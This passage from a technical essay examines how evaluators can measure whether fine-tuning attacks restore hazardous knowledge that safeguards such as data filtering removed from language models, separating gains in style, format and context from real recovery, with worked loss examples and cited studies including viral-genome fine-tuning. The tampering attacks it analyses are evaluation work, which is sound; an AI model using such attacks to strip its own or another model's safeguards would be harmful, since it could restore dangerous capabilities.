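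|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Control | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The loss fell by about 0.83 bits per base on the genomes used for fine-tuning and by 0.11 on the held-out ones. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the training sequences, and testing on them would have greatly exaggerated the recovery. On the held-out genomes, the difference from the control was not statistically significant, though 12 genomes are too few to rule out a modest effect. The control also improved slightly. Black and colleagues had shortened the stretch of DNA that the model processes at once, and they suspect that this damaged the model and that fine-tuning on any virus repaired some of the damage.

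They also tested whether the models could predict which mutations in one viral protein would help the virus escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. The original model and the control did no better than chance. The model fine-tuned on human viruses had an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and a specialized tool had 0.8. An evaluator who saw only the perplexities would have reported no significant recovery beyond the control, while the functional test suggested a slight one. That gain is small and comes from a single protein, so the test needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

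Black and colleagues give another reason to doubt that perplexity suits safety testing. Someone who wants to cause harm can tolerate many failures, so a model with high perplexity that very occasionally produces a working and unfamiliar design could be more dangerous than one with low perplexity that only imitates known sequences. They did not test generation, but Ye and colleagues had models complete viral genes and compared the predicted protein structures with the natural ones. Only 22 of 1,143 pairs had broadly the same fold, and the best matches tended to be short proteins and proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. Some models with acceptable losses also generated genes whose short base patterns differed markedly from those in natural genes.

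## Separating knowledge from style, formatting and context

In Black and colleagues' experiment, the control copy of Evo 2 became slightly better at predicting human viruses after fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria. With prose, a model has many more ways to improve its predictions without learning the subject. Fine-tuning on research papers teaches it their wording and layout, and the earlier parts of a long passage contain some of the facts needed to predict the rest. An evaluator who scores private hazardous passages has to separate these effects from recovered knowledge.

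### What else a model learns from research papers

Style contains little information but affects many tokens. *From Style to Facts* (2025) estimates that learning a writing tone takes about 5 bits, enough to pick one tone out of 32. Learning an arbitrary number between 1 and 1,000 takes about 10 bits. But learning the tone can lower the loss throughout a document, while learning the number lowers it on only a token or two.

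In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much of what chat training changes is style. They had chat models answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token in the answers. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and only 5–7% fell outside its top three. The latter were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank", or the openings of refusals. Words that stated facts rarely shifted. Ranks are a coarse measure, though, because a token can stay first while its probability, and so its loss, changes a lot. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained on reasoning problems. Much of the shift from supervised fine-tuning again seemed to concern what to say and how to present it.

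Style also seems to settle sooner than knowledge. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and tested them at 18 points during training. A judge model's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens. The mix of words in the answers took 1.9 billion tokens to settle, and accuracy on medical exams took 3.5 billion. The judge's scores for clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its scores for factual accuracy kept rising. Only six models allowed a direct comparison of preference and exam accuracy, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The evidence that preference settles before accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that accuracy takes twice as many tokens.

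Headings and citations are probably even easier to predict. After a few papers, a model can expect "Methods" to come after "Introduction" and "et al." to come after a surname in brackets, but this doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Experts can leave headings and references out of the private passages, or the evaluator can leave those tokens out of the average.

Bits per byte makes models from different families easier to compare, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that the result still depends on the tokenizer. They scored untrained models that gave every vocabulary entry the same probability. With 200,000 entries, each token contributes about 17.6 bits. If one tokenizer splits a 100-byte sentence into 20 tokens and another into 15, the untrained models score 3.52 and 2.64 bits per byte, a difference of 0.88. Schaeffer and Koyejo found the same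 difference between two released tokenizers on English web text.

### The same drop from ten facts or from style

Suppose ten of a passage's 500 tokens carry critical details, and each has a loss of 6 nats. If fine-tuning teaches the model these details and the loss on each of the ten tokens falls to 1 nat, the probability of each rises from about 0.25% to 37%, and the average loss over the passage falls by 0.10 nats per token.

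If fine-tuning instead teaches the model only the passage's style and lowers the loss on every token by 0.10, the average loss also falls by 0.10, but the probability of each critical detail rises to only about 0.27%.

The shape of the loss curve during fine-tuning may not separate knowledge from style either. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the losses of a million individual tokens during pretraining. A typical token's loss stayed high, then dropped over a short stretch of training. Because different tokens dropped at different times, the average fell smoothly. A smooth decline in loss on hazardous passages could therefore come from the model gradually adopting a style or from one detail after another becoming predictable.

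Scoring only the relevant tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, greatly reduces the dilution, but style can also lower the loss on those tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts. The format term is the loss on giving one of the options at all, the decision term is the loss on choosing the correct one, and the rendering term is the loss on its exact wording. Accuracy depends only on the decision term. A similar split works for the loss on a detail in a passage.

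In a bread recipe, the critical token might be the oven temperature. Before fine-tuning, the model assigns a 20% probability to a number at that point, since the writer might have put "a hot oven" instead. One-twentieth of that 20% goes to the correct number, which gives it a probability of 1% and a loss of 4.6 nats. Fine-tuning on other recipes teaches the model that the writer always gives a number, so the probability of some number rises to 90%. The correct number still gets one-twentieth of it, or 4.5%. Its loss has fallen to 3.1 nats, although the model has gained no knowledge of baking bread.

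Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 49 trained models with different tokenizers. In all 16 comparisons, the format term accounted for more of the difference in loss than the decision term did. Format can therefore dominate a loss, but these comparisons don't show how much it would matter after an attack, because the differences came from tokenizers and not from fine-tuning.

### Ninety million tokens or a hundred thousand

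Shilov and colleagues needed about 900 times as many tokens to bring their filtered and SGTM models to parity as Glarou and Jaggi needed for their largest filtered model. Style may also explain this difference.

| | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
| Reference model's training text | Wikipedia | Educational web pages |
| Test text | Wikipedia articles | PubMed papers |
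| Fine-tuning text | Half biology, half other subjects | PubMed papers only |
| Target-domain tokens per step | About 260,000 | 40,960 |
| Tokens to parity | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |

The reference models differ in their training text, which could matter a great deal. In the biology study, the reference model had trained on the same kind of text as the test. The filtered models had also trained on many Wikipedia articles on other subjects, so they could already predict an article's layout. Fine-tuning could teach them little about Wikipedia's form that the reference model hadn't learned, so they had to close most of the gap by learning to predict biology.

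In the medical study, the reference model had trained on web pages and not mainly on PubMed papers, so fine-tuning taught the filtered model a form of writing that the reference model had never specialized in. That advantage could offset the filtered model's missing medical knowledge. Its PubMed loss started only 0.21 nats per token above the reference model's, so a gain of that size from form alone would have made the two losses equal.

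The medical answers fit this explanation, since the filtered model predicted them no better at parity than before the attack. The quick parity therefore looks largely like adaptation to the form of PubMed papers, though neither study set out to measure form. Some of the gain may also come from learning which medical words are common. This is neither format nor factual knowledge, and logit calibration would partly remove its effect.

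Other differences between the studies probably contribute. Model size seems the least important, because Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter filtered model, which is close in size to the Wikipedia models, needed only 0.12 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's tuned learning rate and choice of optimizer probably shortened the attack too. Shilov and colleagues used much larger batches. A single step of their attack contained more biology text than the whole attack on the filtered medical model contained medical text, so they could not have measured parity as early as 0.10 million tokens. Counting steps instead of tokens avoids that problem, but the biology attack still took more than 100 times as many steps (at least 325, against two or three). The studies also differed in their mix of fine-tuning text, subject and filter.

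Fine-tuning the medical reference model on the same 0.10 million tokens of PubMed would test the explanation. If its loss also fell by about 0.2 nats, the filtered model would have matched only a reference model that was unfamiliar with papers, and most of the original gap would remain.

### Subtracting the control passages

The harmless control passages give an estimate of how much fine-tuning lowers the loss through form alone. Suppose an evaluator measures these losses in nats per token:

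| Passages | Safeguarded model | After tampering | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Control | 2.40 | 2.12 | 2.40 |

On the hazardous passages, tampering has closed 0.40 of a gap of 0.60, a recovered fraction of 67%. But the loss on the control passages has fallen by 0.28, although the safeguard had not raised it in the first place. The tampered model now predicts harmless papers better than the reference model does, which suggests that it has learned how papers are written. The correction subtracts that gain:

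corrected fraction = (drop on hazardous passages − drop on control passages) / original gap on hazardous passages

This gives (0.40 − 0.28)/0.60, or 20%. The calculation amounts to assuming that the same fine-tuning would also have lowered the reference model's loss on hazardous passages by 0.28, from 2.00 to 1.72. The tampered model's loss of 2.20 would then still be 0.48 higher than the reference model's.

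The correction assumes that learning the style lowers the loss equally on both sets of passages, and that the gains from style and knowledge are additive. It removes too much if the control passages also contain knowledge that the model learns from the fine-tuning text. Papers on dangerous and harmless microbes, for example, describe many of the same laboratory techniques. If 0.10 of the 0.28 came from learning such techniques, and the techniques also matter for the hazardous procedure, the evaluator should subtract only 0.18, which gives a recovered fraction of 37%. Control passages from a more distant subject reduce this overlap but match the style less closely.

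It also removes too much if matching the style can lower the loss more on the control passages than on the target passages. A model can't gain 0.28 nats on a token that already has a loss of 0.05, so a set with many easy tokens gains less from style than its average loss suggests.

The correction removes too little when the safeguard has specifically suppressed the style of hazardous documents, as gradient ascent can. Fine-tuning then restores that style, but the control passages show no matching gain in likelihood because their style was never suppressed.

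A second fine-tuning run avoids some of these assumptions. The evaluator fine-tunes another copy of the safeguarded model on the same number of tokens from harmless papers, then scores it on the hazardous passages. Any improvement estimates the style gain on those same passages. If their loss falls from 2.60 to 2.35, the evaluator subtracts 0.25 instead of 0.28, and the recovered fraction is 25%. But fine-tuning on harmless papers can still bring back knowledge hidden in the weights, as ordinary Wikipedia text did with the circuit-breaking models, so this version can also subtract real recovery.

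Subtraction also makes the result noisier. If each of the two drops has a standard error of 0.03 nats and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.042 nats. The corrected 20% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 34%, even if the evaluator knew the original gap exactly.

Even when style stays constant, a model's loss can fall without the model learning facts it can use. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three chat models on the latest versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages. The models had probably seen older versions of most pages, so the facts had changed but the style had not. Perplexity fell with every pass over the text, but in OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the score for answers about the pages rose from about 41% to a peak of 49% after two passes and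 then fell. When the researchers trained a smaller model on 100 pages for 100 passes, its score peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

Part of that decline may come from the models getting worse at answering questions, since their accuracy on unrelated tests also fell and the score counts words shared with a reference answer. Even so, an evaluator who stopped the attack at the lowest loss would have missed the point where the models answered best.

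### The same content in other formats

If fine-tuning has recovered knowledge, the loss should fall however the experts present that knowledge. The experts could write each procedure as a section of a paper, a numbered list and an informal email, while the attacker fine-tunes only on papers. A recovered fraction of 67% on the papers but 15% on the lists and emails would suggest the model had mostly learned to predict papers. The reference model also needs a score in every format, since some formats are harder to predict than others.

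A low score on an unfamiliar format is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have learned the facts but be unable to connect them with an email's wording. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), a theoretical paper that models syntax and knowledge separately, recommends teaching new facts in familiar formats so that the model doesn't have to learn an unfamiliar syntax first. By the same reasoning, an attacker whose papers look very different from the model's original training text would spend the first part of the attack teaching the model their format.

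### Changing one detail

If the experts also write a version of each passage with one detail altered, as suggested earlier in connection with the truth ratio, the evaluator can subtract one log-probability from the other:

margin = log p(correct version) − log p(altered version)

The text before the altered detail is identical in both versions, so its contribution to the margin cancels exactly. Much of the effect of style after that detail cancels too. In the bread example, learning that recipes give temperatures as numbers made both the correct temperature and a wrong one 4.5 times as probable. If both started at 1%, both rise to 4.5% and the margin stays at zero. If the model then learns the correct temperature and gives it 45%, while the wrong one stays at 4.5%, the margin rises to 2.3 nats.

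*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies this idea to a model's internal activations, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's cancels the topic and form they share. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes comparing likelihoods to test factual knowledge, for example the likelihoods of "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" as the capital of France.

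If there is only one wrong alternative, a model that guesses will prefer the correct version about half the time. *Under the Influence* (2026), which removes training sentences that state particular facts, ranks the right answer by likelihood among 5 to 60 candidates. With its average of about 32 candidates, guessing would put the right answer first about 3% of the time. For a private protocol, the evaluator could generate many altered quantities automatically, and the experts would only have to remove any that would also work.

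The correct detail may also be the more common one. A model with no knowledge of a particular procedure could still assign a higher likelihood to 37 °C than to 34 °C because biologists often keep cells at 37 °C. The evaluator should therefore look at how much the margin changes during tampering and how close it comes to the reference model's margin, and should include details whose correct values are unusual.

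Success on such pairs does not guarantee that a model would write the correct detail itself. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) found that pairs written by people can be misleading about what translation models generate, especially when the pairs differ greatly from the models' own output. It recommends using machine-generated text to build pairs for testing what a model generates. For hazardous subjects, the model would then have to write the dangerous text that a likelihood test is meant to avoid.

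### Facts that the passage supplies

A passage becomes easier to predict as it goes on. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) explains that if the statistics of the text stay roughly the same throughout, a well-trained model's average uncertainty about the next token can't increase as it sees more context.

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, measured the effect of context by giving models different amounts of the preceding text. Most of the improvement in prediction came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens. Names were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but they are easy to repeat once they have appeared. Once GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had 162 tokens of context, it predicted names better than common nouns, and it kept improving on names as the context grew.

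A model might have a loss of 8 nats on a protocol's first mention of a substance and 0.2 on each of the next four. The average over the five mentions is 1.76, which makes the model look much better informed than it is. The evaluator should score each critical detail at its first mention, because later mentions mostly test whether the model can copy from earlier in the text.

Earlier sentences can also reveal a detail without stating it. To detect this, the evaluator can use Cífka and Liutkus's method, scoring the detail several times and giving the model only the preceding 20, 100 or 400 tokens. If the tampered model predicts the detail well only when its context includes a particular paragraph, that paragraph supplies much of the information. The evaluator needs to score the reference model the same way, since even a model with full knowledge needs enough context to identify which procedure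 the text describes.

A simpler check is to plot the loss by position. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains that if tokens at position 100 are easier to predict than tokens at position 90, the ten extra tokens of context must have helped, provided that the text is equally difficult at both positions. Difficulty is roughly equal across positions when long documents are cut at random points, but not in a complete passage with an introduction and a list of steps. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reduces the curve to one score, the loss in an early window minus the loss in a later one.

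Suppose tampering lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.6 on the first 100 tokens of the hazardous passages and from 2.2 to 2.1 on the last 100. The early-to-late score then falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Recovered knowledge would produce this pattern because the model would depend less on the passage for its facts.

Learning the style of papers would also produce this pattern. Lin and colleagues found that the difference between chat models and base models shrinks over the course of an answer, presumably because the base model can infer from the text so far how to continue. Fine-tuning on papers should likewise help most at the start of a passage, when the model has seen little of the passage's style. The evaluator therefore has to subtract the control passages' curve at each position.

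Another option is to supply the style in advance. Lin and colleagues found that a fixed prompt with as few as three example answers let some base models match or surpass their chat versions without further training. An evaluator could place two or three harmless papers before every hazardous passage and score only the passage. The safeguarded, tampered and reference models would then all have the same examples of the format in their context, so fine-tuning should raise scores less by teaching style and format. The harmless papers should come from a neighbouring field, so that they show the usual phrasing without revealing the critical details.
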